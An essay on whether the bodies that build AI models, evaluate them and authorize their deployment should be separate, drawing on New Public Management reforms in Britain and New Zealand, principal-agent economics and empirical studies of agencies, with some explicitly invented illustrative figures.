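# Should the bodies that build AI, evaluate it and authorize its deployment be separate?

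## The three functions and the public-sector reforms that divided similar ones

Building an artificial intelligence (AI) model, testing whether it is dangerous and deciding whether people may use it are separate jobs, though one organization can do them all. The companies that train the most capable models have mostly done all three, sometimes with help from outside testers. Several 2026 proposals, including some bills, would give the testing, the release decision or both to other bodies. Supporters argue that a company that stands to earn money from a model is a poor judge of its safety.

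Governments have often run into the drawbacks of splitting a task between organizations. From the 1980s on, ministers in Britain, New Zealand and many other countries broke large departments into smaller units with separate tasks and targets, a movement that scholars named New Public Management. How much their experience applies to AI depends on what the reformers separated and why.

### Four functions

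Suppose a company, the developer, has trained a new model and plans to sell access to it next month. A team spends two weeks trying to get the model to break into practice computer networks, and reports that it broke into four out of ten. The team also examines the company's safety case, the written argument that the model is safe enough to use. This team is the evaluator, whether its members work for the company, a private testing firm or a government laboratory. The authorizer is whoever then reads the report and has the power to allow, delay or forbid the launch.

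A result of four out of ten means little until someone, the standard-setter, decides how many is too many. People who design oversight schemes often combine this fourth function with one of the other three without comment, but the choice matters a good deal. If the developer sets the threshold, it faces only its own standard, even if it hires an independent evaluator. If the evaluator sets it, the evaluator has in effect decided whether to launch, and the authorizer only formally approves the decision. If the authorizer sets it, it can lower the threshold when it wants a launch to go ahead.

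Deployment, too, has more than one meaning. A developer can use a model inside the company to write code or run experiments well before releasing it to customers. An authorizer who can approve or block only the release to customers has no authority over that internal use.

To stop a dangerous model, someone must detect the danger, someone must report it, and someone must act on the report. Dividing the work between organizations can help with one step and hurt another. An outside evaluator has less reason than the developer to hide a bad result, but it may be less likely to find one because it knows less about where to look.

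### Degrees of separation

Two bodies can be separate in five respects: legal form, funding, staff, access to information and decision rights. An evaluator described as independent may be separate from the developer in only some of these. A testing firm may be a separate company but depend on fees from the developer whose models it tests. Its staff may have come from that developer and hope to return. They may see the finished model but none of the records of how the developer trained it, and they may have no right to publish their findings or stop a launch.

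Such mixtures are common in government. Under New Zealand's *State Sector Act 1988*, the State Services Commissioner, the official who oversaw the public service, had to act independently of the minister in most decisions about individual employees. But the prime minister recommended who got the post and could add to its functions. Ministers had even more control over the executive agencies that Britain began to set up in the same year. Chief executives ran the agencies day to day, but Talbot and Talbot point out in *One step forward, two steps back*, a history of the program, that every agency stayed inside the civil service and none rested on legislation, so a minister could create or abolish one at will.

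Political scientists call the transfer of public tasks from a ministry to semi-autonomous bodies *agencification*. The word covers bodies with their own statute and board, but also the British agencies, which were legally part of their departments. A finding about "agencies" may therefore concern bodies with very little separation from their ministries.

Distance from the developer can also limit what an evaluator learns. A state laboratory with its own budget and premises keeps its distance but may learn only what the developer chooses to send. An embedded assessor, an outside evaluator who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's, gives up some distance to get more information.

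### New Public Management

In *A Public Management for All Seasons?*, the political scientist Christopher Hood (1991) treated the movement's name as a loose label for similar doctrines that had dominated administrative reform in many rich countries since the late 1970s, and he listed seven. Under these doctrines, managers should have active, visible control of their organizations and work to explicit, preferably numerical, standards of performance. Their resources and rewards should depend on measured results. "Monolithic" departments should be split into smaller units, each with its own budget, that deal with one another at arm's length. Public bodies should also compete for work, borrow private firms' management style and spend less.

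Hood warned that the seven doctrines were not fully consistent, partly because they came from two sources. One was a branch of economics concerned with incentives, choice and competition, and the other was business management, with its belief in giving capable managers wide discretion. The doctrines conflict most clearly over accountability, the duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Reformers justified giving managers strong control by arguing that accountability needs clearly assigned responsibility. But they also broke departments into many pieces, and critics cited by Hood complained that this made government more opaque and made it easier for officials to shift blame.

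In Britain the break-up followed a report, *Improving Management in Government: The Next Steps*. Kate Jenkins, Karen Caines and Andrew Jackson of the prime minister's Efficiency Unit wrote it after earlier savings drives had disappointed. Talbot and Talbot recount that auditors in 1986 could find only £51 million of the £215 million in savings that the unit's reviews had identified. The government received the report in March 1987, about three months before the June general election, and held it back until early 1988. *The Next Steps* proposed that agencies carry out the government's executive work while departments set policy and resources. Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher accepted the plan in her statement to the House of Commons, *Civil Service Management*, and gave its purpose as "better value for money through personal responsibility". In a written answer in Hansard (1988), her civil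 service minister, Richard Luce, also promised better service to the public. The program began with three agencies and about 6,000 staff, and at its height included 78 percent of civil servants.

New Zealand relied more on theory. Its Treasury made the case for reform in *Government Management*, a 1987 brief for the re-elected Labour government. Hood thought the brief was the closest thing the movement had to a manifesto. The State Sector Act followed in March 1988, and its stated purposes included efficiency and responsible management. It replaced permanent department heads with chief executives on fixed terms, and made the chief executives, rather than a central commission, the employers of their departments' staff. The Treasury and the State Services Commission later ordered a review of the reforms, *The Spirit of Reform*, by Allen Schick (1996). Schick largely admired the reforms, but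 observed that the Treasury had deduced the failings of government from economic theory and offered only slim evidence for them.

Parliament repealed the State Sector Act in 2020. One reason given in the *Public Service Legislation Bill* was that public servants lacked incentives to act as one system. This is a complaint about fragmentation, where one task is split among several bodies, so no one sees or directs all of it.

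### What the reformers divided

Britain and New Zealand both split policy from operations, so that a small ministry or department advises on what to do and an agency does it. The British aim was mainly managerial. Reformers believed that a chief executive with a budget, targets and a free hand would run a benefits office or a vehicle inspectorate better than a minister's advisers could. New Zealand's Treasury also worried about what it called producer capture. It argued that an agency that exists to deliver a policy will tend to advise ministers to keep that policy. Whitcombe, in *Changes in structural design in the New Zealand social services sector*, traces the country's separate policy ministries to the same belief, that providers, officials and professionals had captured policymaking.

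Schick recounts that the Treasury also warned of the opposite danger, that policy advisers cut off from operations would give bad advice, and urged them to keep close ties with the agencies. In the Commons, the Labour member Robert Sheldon raised the same concern with Thatcher. He said that policy often changes because of what people learn in carrying it out, and asked how the agencies would pass on what they learned. She answered his question about audit but not this one, though she had earlier told another member that she hoped civil servants would move more between policy and management. Information loss occurs when one body holds knowledge that another needs but never receives. In AI, the equivalent split would be between a ministry that writes the safety standard and a separate laboratory that tests models against it.

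Another reform separated purchasers from providers. New Zealand ministers bought "outputs" from departments at a negotiated price, under annual agreements, and could in principle buy from someone else. The reformers wanted ministers to know what they were paying for and providers to feel some competition. Schick judged that such an arrangement works best where buyers have a real choice of sellers and the two sides can deal with each other at arm's length, and that most government services met neither condition. He also noted that the minister owned the department as well as buying from it. A buyer cares much less than an owner about whether the department will still be any good in ten years, and the buyer's view had come to dominate. Anyone designing AI evaluation faces similar questions about who commissions the evaluator, who pays, and whether there are enough competent evaluators to choose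 among.

The division between regulator and operator is the closest to the AI case and the one New Public Management explains least, since it is not among Hood's seven doctrines. It came largely with the sale of state enterprises. A ministry that runs the telephones can set its own prices and rules, but when a private company runs them, someone else has to hold it to its obligations. The British government created Oftel to do this when it sold British Telecom in 1984. The purpose was to restrain a monopoly and keep it from dictating terms to its rivals. In the AI case, the developer corresponds to the operator and the authorizer to the regulator, though a telephone regulator is concerned mainly with prices and competition.

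### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Most of these reforms separated the bodies that decided on public services from those that delivered them. Both worked for the same government, and the reformers wanted better value for money. The AI proposals aim to remove a conflict of interest by separating the companies that build AI from those who check it, either the state or private evaluators that the state licenses.

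The British papers show that the reformers cared little about independent checking. *Improving Management in Government*, a set of confidential Home Civil Service papers sent to ministers in January 1988, set out how an agency would work. Ministers would approve its targets, the chief executive would report each year on how well the agency had met them, and the parent department would then judge whether the chief executive had succeeded. A ministerial answer in Hansard (1991) likewise said that departments should help ministers both to set the targets and to hold chief executives to account. In the terms used for AI, one department held the roles of standard-setter and authorizer and much of the evaluator's role, and the agency being evaluated supplied the data. The National Audit Office, Parliament's auditor, provided an outside check, but it had that role before the reform. Evidence that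 agencies did well or badly is therefore not evidence about independent evaluation.

Success also means different things in the two cases. A licensing agency does the same task many thousands of times, and anyone can count the licenses and calculate the cost of each. An AI evaluator exists to catch rare and serious dangers. If it passed every model quickly and cheaply, it would score well on the usual measures of efficiency until one of those models caused a disaster.

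Selection also skews the record of these reforms, which comes disproportionately from tasks already judged easy to separate. The Home Civil Service papers told departments to look for work that they could mark off as a discrete unit, and warned that tasks in which policy was inextricable from daily operations would probably not be suitable. New Zealand's Treasury likewise advised deciding case by case, and some departments there never separated policy from services. AI testing may not be easy to separate, since a good test may depend on knowing how the developer built the model.

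Two of these problems should also arise with AI, because they come from dividing the work and hardly depend on why it was divided. One is information loss. If advisers and agencies under the same minister had trouble sharing what they knew, a company with trade secrets and lawyers will probably share less with a government laboratory. A minister could rewrite an agency's instructions or take the work back into the department, but officials dealing with a company have only the powers that the law gives them. The other problem is blame shifting, which means using the division of tasks to blame a failure on a body that did not control its cause. A developer could say that the evaluator had passed its system, and the evaluator could say that it had been asked only a narrow question.

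Schick's account suggests a third, somewhat less certain. Managers who work to detailed written specifications can come to treat the list as their whole duty and disregard whatever is not on it. Evaluators who test against a fixed standard face the same temptation, and a new model may be dangerous in a way the standard does not cover.

Of the reformers' concerns, producer capture is the closest to the motive behind the AI proposals, because both involve people whose interests bias their advice. But the Treasury arrived at this concern by reasoning and did little to measure the problem, so its work offers the AI proposals an argument but very little evidence. Experiments on auditors, inquiries into accidents and the record of AI testing are better suited to showing whether evaluators are lenient with those who pay them, whether outsiders find dangers that insiders miss, and whether an authorizer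 acts on an unfavorable report.

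## Economic theory: what dividing tasks does to incentives and information

Economists have developed the New Zealand Treasury's style of reasoning into mathematical models in which people pursue their own interests and cannot see everything that others do. Most of these models have a principal, who wants some work done, and an agent, who does it. The models describe builders, managers and regulated firms rather than AI, and each result holds only under its assumptions.

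### Why a team rewarded for launches may test too little

Suppose a developer pays its staff a bonus for releasing an AI model on time and also expects them to search it for dangers. The developer can check the launch date but can't easily check how hard anyone searched, because staff may report no dangers either when the model is safe or when they haven't looked hard enough.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs of this kind. Their agent divides attention among several tasks. The principal sees only an imperfect measure of the results, and pays a fixed sum plus a reward in proportion to that measure. The agent dislikes risk, so rewards based on a noisy measure are expensive: the principal has to compensate the agent for the gamble. If the tasks do not compete for the agent's attention, the best rate of reward for each one is

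α = B′ / (1 + r C″ σ²)

where B′ is the value to the principal of a little more effort, r is the agent's dislike of risk, C″ is how quickly extra effort becomes more burdensome, and σ² is the noise in the measure. The noisier the measure, the weaker the reward should be.

When tasks do compete, a reward for one draws attention away from the others. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a builder remodeling a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not whether the builder takes care, and a careless job is worth nothing to the owner even if it is finished on time. The builder will do a certain amount of work for a fixed fee and does not mind how it is divided between speed and care. Any bonus for punctuality then leads the builder to put all of that work into speed and none into care, so the best contract has no bonus, even if the builder is indifferent to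 risk.

A developer could apply this by scrapping launch bonuses, but the company itself would still earn money from launches. Holmstrom and Milgrom also modeled a principal who divides many small tasks between two identical agents. They found that each task should be the responsibility of only one agent. One agent should get the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong rewards, and the other should get the tasks that are hard to measure, with weak rewards and a lighter load. In AI, builders could get bonuses while evaluators got fixed salaries.

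This argument supports separating the jobs, but two departments of one company could do them, since both agents work for the same principal, who benefits from both kinds of work. The case for an outside evaluator also requires assuming that the company's leaders would sometimes rather not hear about a danger.

They also show that the harder it is to measure someone's main work, the more tightly the principal should restrict that person's other paid activities. An evaluator's thoroughness is very hard to measure, which is a reason to stop evaluators from selling other services to the developers they test.

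Holmstrom and Milgrom assumed that a principal can regroup tasks freely, though they acknowledged that quality and output cannot always be separated. A more serious limit for AI, which they mention in a footnote, is that the assignment of jobs in their model does not affect what the principal knows. The model therefore leaves out information loss, the main danger of separation.

Different assumptions can also reverse the result. *Optimal Task Assignments* (Balmaceda, 2016) assumes that agents are indifferent to risk and that their pay depends on a single overall measure of performance. The principal can bring about any combination of efforts with specialists, but only some combinations with one agent doing both tasks, though each of those costs less. The principal prefers to combine the tasks unless they complement each other and success is worth fairly little.

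### Two investigators with opposite aims

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives a reason to prefer two partisan evaluators to one neutral evaluator. In its model, a decision-maker can side with cause A, side with cause B or leave things as they are. Searching for evidence for one cause takes effort K and succeeds with probability x. The decision-maker should side with a cause if evidence turns up for that cause alone, and leave things as they are if it turns up for both or neither. Nobody can forge evidence, but the decision-maker cannot see how hard anyone searched and can tie pay only to the final decision.

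When one investigator is supposed to search for evidence on both sides, a decision to change nothing may mean that the investigator found evidence for both or did no work. Paying for that outcome would reward idleness, so the investigator must be paid only when one side wins. But a second search can then cancel the reward from the first by finding evidence for the other side. If each search finds evidence with probability x, one search brings payment with probability x and two bring it with probability 2x(1 − x). The second search therefore adds x(1 − 2x) to the probability of payment, which is zero when x is one half and negative when x is higher.

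Two advocates, each paid when their own cause wins, do not have this problem. Searching raises an advocate's chance of payment from zero to x(1 − x). If x is 0.3, two advocates cost the decision-maker 2K on average, just enough to cover their effort, while a single investigator costs 3.5K. If x is one half or more, no such payment will make the single investigator search on both sides. An investigator who can hide evidence creates a further problem, because one who finds evidence for both causes earns more by showing only one piece.

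A developer already advocates launching its AI model, so on this reasoning its counterpart should gain from proving the model dangerous, much as some software companies pay outsiders who find security flaws. *Partisan Advocates*, a later article in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, likewise found that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones.

This appears to conflict with the advice to pay evaluators a flat salary. The difference is that Holmstrom and Milgrom's agents do some work without a bonus, whereas an advocate searches for evidence only if rewarded. AI testing partly resembles both cases. A recording of an AI model breaking into a network is good evidence of danger, and an authorizer can reward whoever produces it. Evidence of safety is much harder to verify, because it consists largely of searches that found nothing. An advocate rewarded for showing danger also has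 a reason to withhold reassuring results. In the calculation, the two advocates are equally likely to find evidence, which is doubtful in practice when one of them is the company that holds the training records.

### Making deals with the developer harder

An evaluator or authorizer may also come to serve the company it oversees, which economists call capture. Laffont and Martimort (1999) asked in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* whether splitting a regulator in two makes this less likely. The firm in their model has private information about several parts of its business. Regulators can uncover some of it, but they are self-interested and may offer to stay silent for a bribe. To keep them honest, the government has to pay them at least as much for reporting what they find as the firm would pay them to hide it.

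Dividing information between two regulators weakens their position when they bargain with the firm over bribes. Suppose hiding one flaw is worth 10 to the firm if a second flaw also stays hidden, but only 4 if the second comes out. A single regulator who knows about both can ask for 10 to hide the first. A regulator who doesn't know what a colleague has found can ask for no more than 4 to be sure that the firm accepts. The government can then pay less to match the bribe. Laffont and Martimort found that separation improves social welfare, provided that regulators make only offers the firm would accept whatever its circumstances.

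Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010), in *The Public Management of Risk*, applied similar reasoning to safety. In their model, a firm can take costly precautions against an accident, and inspectors may check on it before an accident, afterwards, or at both times. If the same body does both checks, it can spread a bribe over more occasions and so conceal it more easily. If a different body investigates afterwards, it may expose both the missing precautions and the earlier bribe. Separation makes capture harder and, in this model, leads to more investigations after accidents. Hiriart and colleagues therefore questioned the US Department of Energy's merger of an office that mainly checked compliance with safety standards and one that mainly investigated accidents.

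Both papers assume a firm already has outside regulators and consider separating those regulators from one another, so they have no bearing on whether a developer should test its own AI models. They do support separating the evaluator from the authorizer, and having someone other than the body that approved an AI model investigate any harm it causes. In AI, open bribery is probably less of a worry than respectable offers from a developer, such as future contracts, jobs and continued access. The papers' reasoning applies only to the extent that these offers work like bribes.

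Splitting regulators also has drawbacks. Hiriart and colleagues cite work by Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny in which several officials each demand a bribe from the same firm, and together take more than one official would. Caro Burnett and Carrasco (2011), in *Coordination and the Provision of Incentives to a Common Regulated Firm*, found that two regulators who do not fully coordinate monitor a firm too heavily but set it easier cost targets. Laffont and Meleu (2001), in *Separation of powers and development*, concluded that separation is worth more in developing countries as a defense against corruption, but that the same conditions make it more expensive to set up. The problem may be similar in AI, where governments with few experts of their own are the most vulnerable to capture and would also find it hardest to staff two bodies.

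On the other hand, a split can make it harder for regulators to back down. Martimort (1999), in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, attributed the existence of several regulators to governments' limited ability to commit themselves. In this model, two regulators reach less efficient decisions than one, but the firm has more trouble reopening the terms. That would help an authorizer under pressure to relax a standard the week before a launch.

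### What outsiders do not learn

All the arguments for separation so far assume that the separate body can get the information it needs. Armstrong and Sappington note in a survey of regulatory theory that a regulator typically knows less about an industry than the firms in it. Separation can widen that gap by giving outsiders less reason to learn or insiders less reason to tell them.

*Optimal Task Design* (Khalil, Kim and Shin, 2006) examines whether the same agent should plan a project and carry it out when the employer cannot observe what the planning produced. A planner who will also do the work can use what they learn, so combining the tasks can encourage careful planning. Khalil and colleagues found that partial integration encourages planning best, because the value of the information does not rise steadily as the tasks become more integrated. The threat of giving the work to a second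 agent can also make the planner easier to motivate. The drawback is that the employer distorts the size of the project and, Khalil and colleagues note, may invest more than would be ideal.

The engineers who train an AI model are in a similar position. They learn about its flaws partly because they have to work with it, while an evaluator who sees only the finished product doesn't have that reason to study its history. Embedding an assessor with the developer partly integrates the two tasks. But Khalil and colleagues studied how to get an agent to gather information, whereas developers are more often accused of having the information and a reason to play it down.

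*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) shows the effect on the authorizer most clearly. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. In its model, a principal must choose one project from several, or none. An agent investigates and, with probability e, learns what every project would bring. The principal also investigates and learns this with probability E. Some projects are so bad that neither would pick a project without knowing what it would bring. The principal's favorite project is worth B to her. The agent's favorite is worth αB to the principal on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far that project also serves her interests.

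If the principal has learned enough, she chooses her own favorite. If she has not, and the agent proposes something, she approves it, because αB is better than nothing. Before counting the cost of her own research, she can expect

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B

The agent gets his way with probability (1 − E)e. If E is 0.2 and e is 0.9, that comes to 72 percent, although the principal has the right to overrule him every time.

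An AI authorizer with a small staff would likewise usually follow the evaluator, and if the evaluator got most of its information from the developer, the developer would keep much of the real authority. Aghion and Tirole found that principals learn less about each decision when they oversee many agents, and investigate only briefly when a product will soon be obsolete. Both conditions are likely in AI, where developers replace their products within months.

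A footnote in the paper offers a partial remedy for blind approval. The principal approves blindly only because she expects an average proposal to be better than no project. If instead one of the plausible projects would harm her, and she can verify any evidence the agent shows her, she can refuse to approve anything until he proves that his proposal is not the harmful one. Requiring a safety case before release works the same way. Even an ignorant authorizer has some power if it refuses by default, provided that developers can produce evidence of safety that it can check.

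The right to refuse also affects what people will tell the authorizer. In an extension of the model, the agent can share early information that makes the principal's own research easier. If the principal can overrule him, he shares it only when her preferred project would benefit him enough, so he withholds it when their aims are far apart. An agent with the final say can share it safely, because the principal can't use it to impose a project he dislikes. A developer that opens its records to an evaluator with no power over its launches may therefore become less open once the evaluator's findings can block one. An authorizer with a veto will need a legal right to information, because the developer may no longer volunteer it.

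### An invented example

Whether these gains outweigh the losses depends on all three steps needed to stop a dangerous AI model. Let d be the chance that the evaluator detects the danger, r the chance that it reports a danger it has detected, and a the chance that the authorizer acts on that report. The chance of stopping the model is d × r × a.

The numbers below are invented to show how the steps interact. A developer that does everything itself knows where to look, so it detects 80 percent of dangers. But its staff report only half of what they find, and its managers act on 60 percent of the reports. Separate bodies detect fewer dangers, but they report a larger share of what they find and act on a larger share of the reports.

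| Arrangement (invented figures) | Detection | Reporting | Action | Chance of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer tests and decides | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Outside evaluator, outside authorizer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.43 |
| Outside evaluator, developer decides | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.32 |
| Outside evaluator with poor access, outside authorizer | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| Outside evaluator, authorizer that rarely overrules the developer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.22 |

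With these figures, full separation stops 43 percent of dangerous AI models, while the combined body stops 24 percent. Most of the improvement comes from reporting. The advantage disappears if poor access cuts the outside evaluator's detection rate below one third, because one third times 0.9 times 0.8 is 0.24. It also disappears if the outside authorizer acts on fewer than about 44 percent of reports, which could happen if it lacks the knowledge to challenge the developer.

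The table assumes that separation replaces the developer's own checks, but a developer could keep testing alongside an outside evaluator. If each system kept its own chance of stopping the AI model and the two failed independently, at least one would stop it 57 percent of the time. But their failures would probably be related, since both might rely on the same tests or miss the same new kind of danger. The developer might also test less once someone else was checking. Aghion and Tirole found a similar effect among several owners of one business, who may each monitor less because they share the benefit.

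### False alarms and delay

Separation cannot be judged only by the chance of stopping a dangerous AI model, since an authorizer that blocked every launch would stop them all. Separation may well let fewer dangerous AI models through but block more safe ones, because an outside authorizer takes the blame for a disaster but loses little if a safe AI model is delayed. Aghion and Tirole add that someone is more likely to use a veto when several principals with conflicting interests each hold one.

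Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5 of every 100 new AI models are dangerous, and that the combined body stops 1.2 of them on average while the separate bodies stop 2.2. Suppose also that the combined body wrongly blocks 1 percent of the safe models and the separate bodies block 8 percent. For every 100 new models, separation then stops about one more dangerous model, but it also wrongly blocks between six and seven more safe ones and delays every launch.

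If each launch delay does a tenth as much harm as wrongly blocking a safe AI model, separation is worthwhile when one dangerous model would do more than about 17 times as much harm as a wrongful block. If only 1 in 200 models is dangerous, the harm has to be about 177 times as great. A catastrophe would easily exceed either threshold, but a modest harm might not. The calculation also holds only if waiting prevents the harm, and waiting does not prevent accidents during internal use that the authorizer does not control.

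### The sizes of the effects

Theory cannot provide the numbers in the table, but it gives reasons to expect a separate evaluator to detect fewer problems and to report more of those it finds. It is uncertain whether an outside authorizer would be more or less likely to act on those reports, because it has less to lose by blocking a launch but also knows less about the system.

The theorists mostly cite evidence from ordinary business. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to electronics companies, which tended to employ their own salespeople where individual sales were hard to measure, and to fast-food chains. A franchise owner kept at least 90 percent of sales after royalties, while the manager of a nearly identical company-owned restaurant typically had no bonus tied to sales or profit. These patterns fit Holmstrom and Milgrom's account of how companies set pay, but they don't measure how many more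 dangers a salaried evaluator would report than one who depends on the developer for fees. Experiments that vary who pays the evaluator can measure that difference, and the access AI evaluators have had so far gives some idea of how much they are likely to miss.

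## Statistics, literature reviews and surveys of officials: performance, accountability and coordination

Semi-autonomous agencies carry out more than 70 percent of the public sector's executive tasks in Sweden, Romania, the Netherlands and Britain, according to figures cited in *The Proliferation of Autonomous Agencies* (Meijer, 2016). Governments created many of these agencies expecting them to do the work better and more cheaply than ministries. Researchers have tested that expectation using international rankings, procurement records, earlier evaluations and questionnaires, and their findings depend a good deal on the method.

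The agencies' record is useful evidence on whether, after a split, arm's-length bodies explain their actions better than departments do and whether they continue to cooperate. It is not evidence about independent evaluation.

### Twenty countries compared

In *Agencification and Public Sector Performance*, Overman and van Thiel (2016) compared 20 countries and found that those that had moved more of their public services to agencies had lower public-sector output and efficiency. They concluded that this refuted the economic claims for agencification.

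They had a good reason to study whole countries, since every agency in a country could improve while the public sector as a whole got worse if the agencies stopped working together. Studying the agencies one by one would show only the improvements. Meijer explains, in a review of the dissertation that contains the comparison, that national results also include whatever goes wrong between agencies.

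The performance data came from international comparisons like those the OECD and the World Bank publish. In *Lessen uit verzelfstandiging* (2017), Overman adds that the negative link remained after correcting for each government's spending, how heavy people felt its regulation to be, and how it divided services between market and state. Overman also used answers about the police and the tax office in the European Social Survey to test whether the public is more satisfied with agencies. Sweden's tax office, for example, is an agency, and the Dutch one is not. Agency status explained no difference in satisfaction.

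Data from twenty countries at one point in time are weak evidence about causes. Meijer points out that many of the countries had been communist. Their governments may have turned to agencies because the old central bureaucracy already worked badly, and their ministries often lacked the skills and money to supervise the new agencies. In that case, poor performance would have led to the creation of agencies, and the statistics would look the same. When Overman presented the findings to a panel of experts, many disputed them.

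The results also depend on when governments set up the agencies. In seven of the eight sectors that had agencies before 1980, agencies were associated with better performance. The negative association appeared only in recent years. Meijer suggests that agencies worked in the fields closest to a market, where governments tried them first, and worked less well as the idea spread to other fields. If so, agencies do worse at tasks that are harder to specify and price, and AI testing is probably one of those tasks.

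### Prices paid by agencies and ministries

Cingolani and Fazekas (2019), in *The role of agencification in achieving value-for-money in public spending*, examined the prices that public bodies pay. They listed 308 semi-autonomous agencies in Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom and looked for them in the European Union's register of large public contracts from 2006 to 2016. They found 99, and many of the others had closed or bought too little to appear.

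Before a tender opens, the buyer sets a reference price, usually the most it is willing to pay. Cingolani and Fazekas measured how far below that price the winning bid came. Contracts were not assigned to agencies at random, so to approximate an experiment they paired each agency contract with one from another central government body in the same country and year, for a similar product and a similar sum. For instance, they would compare a health agency's purchase of medicines with a health ministry's.

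Agencies got an average discount of 9.4 percent and the other bodies 6.6 percent, a difference of 2.8 percentage points, with a margin of error from about 1.8 to 3.9. Cingolani and Fazekas put the total saving at about €1.7 billion, on agency spending of €78.7 billion. The number of bidders hardly differed. Agencies chose a winner about five days sooner, but a second matching method reduced the difference to one day, which could easily be chance.

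The average hides a large difference between countries:

| Country | Matched pairs of contracts | Discount, other central bodies | Discount, agencies | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1,220 | 4.3% | 3.5% | −0.8 |
| Spain | 1,207 | 10.4% | 17.7% | +7.3 |
| United Kingdom | 357 | 1.4% | 1.7% | +0.3 |
| All three | 2,784 | 6.6% | 9.4% | +2.8 |

Neither the German nor the British difference is statistically significant. Their average, weighted by the number of contracts, is about half a point in favor of the other central bodies, so all of the average gain comes from Spain.

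Cingolani and Fazekas expected the largest gains in Britain, which had adopted New Public Management most fully. British agencies attracted about two more bidders per contract but took 48 days longer to decide. Spain set out to create ten national agencies under a 2006 law, but many closed before they started work or within a few years, or went back into ministries. The comparison could include only operating agencies, so the Spanish result may overstate the reform's benefits if the weakest agencies closed first. However, a later government closed agencies as part of wider cuts and may not have chosen them for poor performance.

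The advantage was also larger among older agencies, which beat their matched counterparts by 5.2 points, compared with 2 points for agencies less than six years old. Cingolani and Fazekas infer that professional buying takes time to develop, though they compared different agencies of different ages rather than following the same ones over time. Vining, Laurin and Weimer, whose work they summarize, did follow 13 agencies in Québec for ten years, and found that efficiency rose more and more slowly until it leveled off. Both findings suggest that a new body's first few years are a poor guide to what it will eventually achieve. This makes it hard to judge a newly founded AI evaluator while the models it tests are changing every few months.

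### Why the results differ

Agencies could buy more cheaply and still leave the public sector worse off. A hypothetical agency that spends €30 million a year on purchases would save €840,000 by paying 2.8 percent less. If its ministry then hired ten people to supervise it, at €90,000 a year each, they would cost €900,000, more than the agency saved. The procurement data would show only the lower prices. Cingolani and Fazekas say they left out the costs of setting up an agency, monitoring its results and any fragmentation that follows. Figures for whole countries include these costs in principle, but they also reflect everything else that affects how well a country runs.

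The two pairs of researchers also measured different kinds of success. According to Cingolani and Fazekas, Overman and van Thiel calculated value for money by dividing a country's government performance score by its government's spending as a share of national income. A government that scores 60 gets 1.5 if it spends 40 percent of national income and 1.2 if it spends 50 percent. Generous state pensions would lower the figure whether or not an agency paid them. Cingolani and Fazekas used discounts on contracts, a far more exact measure that covers one small part of what an agency does.

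The two studies also identified agencification differently. Overman and van Thiel measured how far it had gone in each country, regardless of how or when it had happened. Cingolani and Fazekas complain that much of the literature counts agencies in this way without observing any reform. They instead looked for particular bodies that had gained legal autonomy. But they did not compare the same body's contracts before and after the change, so a difference between agencies and ministries could still reflect which tasks governments chose to move to agencies.

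Legal status is a rough guide to how a body works. Dan, Jilke and colleagues (2012) report in *Effects of privatization and agencification on citizens and citizenship*, a study for the Dutch Senate, that some agencies act more independently than their statutes allow. Reformers also tended to grant agencies freedom and impose scrutiny at the same time, so a count of agencies cannot separate the effects of the two, which may be opposite. Cingolani and Fazekas cite research by Kim and Cho on 44 executive agencies in Korea, where more autonomy over staff and money was associated with worse performance, while assessment and control of results were associated with better performance.

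The procurement study is more convincing on its own, narrower question. The country comparison addresses the more important question, about the system as a whole, but has too little data to answer it. In *The Effects of New Public Management on the Quality of Public Services*, their introduction to the journal issue that included the procurement study, Lapuente and Van de Walle concluded that the evidence supported neither the worst fears nor the highest hopes about these reforms, and that success depended on the political and administrative setting. That seems a fair reading, but it gives little help to a legislator who has to decide in advance whether the setting is right.

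### What 72 studies of agencies found

Literature reviews can cover many more countries and kinds of agency, but they mix strong evidence with weak. In *The Effects of Agency Reform in Europe*, Dan started with a database of 519 studies of New Public Management reforms, picked out the 72 that dealt with agencies, and examined 28 closely. Dan chose the 28 mainly for the strength of their methods, and partly to cover different countries. The percentages in the review refer to different groups, so they are easy to misquote.

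| Studies | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dealing with agencies | 72 | 14% of the 519 |
| With evidence on outputs or outcomes | 26 | 36% of the 72 |
| With evidence on outcomes | 5 | 7% of the 72 |
| Examined in detail | 28 | 39% of the 72 |
| Reporting trouble with stability, coordination or fragmentation | 13 | 46% of the 28 |

Outputs here are what an organization delivers, such as inspections or medical treatments, and outcomes are the effects on the outside world, such as better health. Most researchers had studied how agencies were managed, not their outputs or outcomes, and the findings on management were fairly favorable. Agencies in Austria, the Netherlands and Britain paid more attention to the people who used their services, and Swedish agencies became more concerned with results.

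Gains in efficiency were harder to establish. Evaluators in Austria reported improvements, but these came largely from cutting staff, and there was too little evidence to tell whether the agencies still delivered as much as before. Dan therefore calls them savings rather than efficiency gains. Dan also cites an international review by Andrews, who found that efficiency rose in more cases than it fell, but that no change was the most common result.

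Poor planning explains part of the uncertainty. Dan and colleagues found that governments often set no objectives when they created an agency, so later evaluators had nothing to measure it against. A legislature that founds an AI evaluator could easily avoid this by stating at the start what the body should achieve and what records it must keep to show whether it has.

### Coordination and fragmentation

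Of the 13 studies behind the 46 percent figure, some found that reorganization had made bodies less stable, others that the center had lost its ability to coordinate, and others that a policy area had become fragmented. The figure shows how often researchers raised such concerns, not how serious the problems were, and it would miss any problems that researchers didn't look for.

Some of the individual findings are more persuasive than the total. Dan cites a comparison by Bouckaert, Peters and Verhoest in which coordination weakened in every country studied. It weakened more in the Netherlands, Sweden, Britain and New Zealand, which had created agencies on a large scale, than in Belgium and France, which had done less. This correlation between creating agencies and losing coordination is better evidence than a list of complaints, although the countries differ in many other ways.

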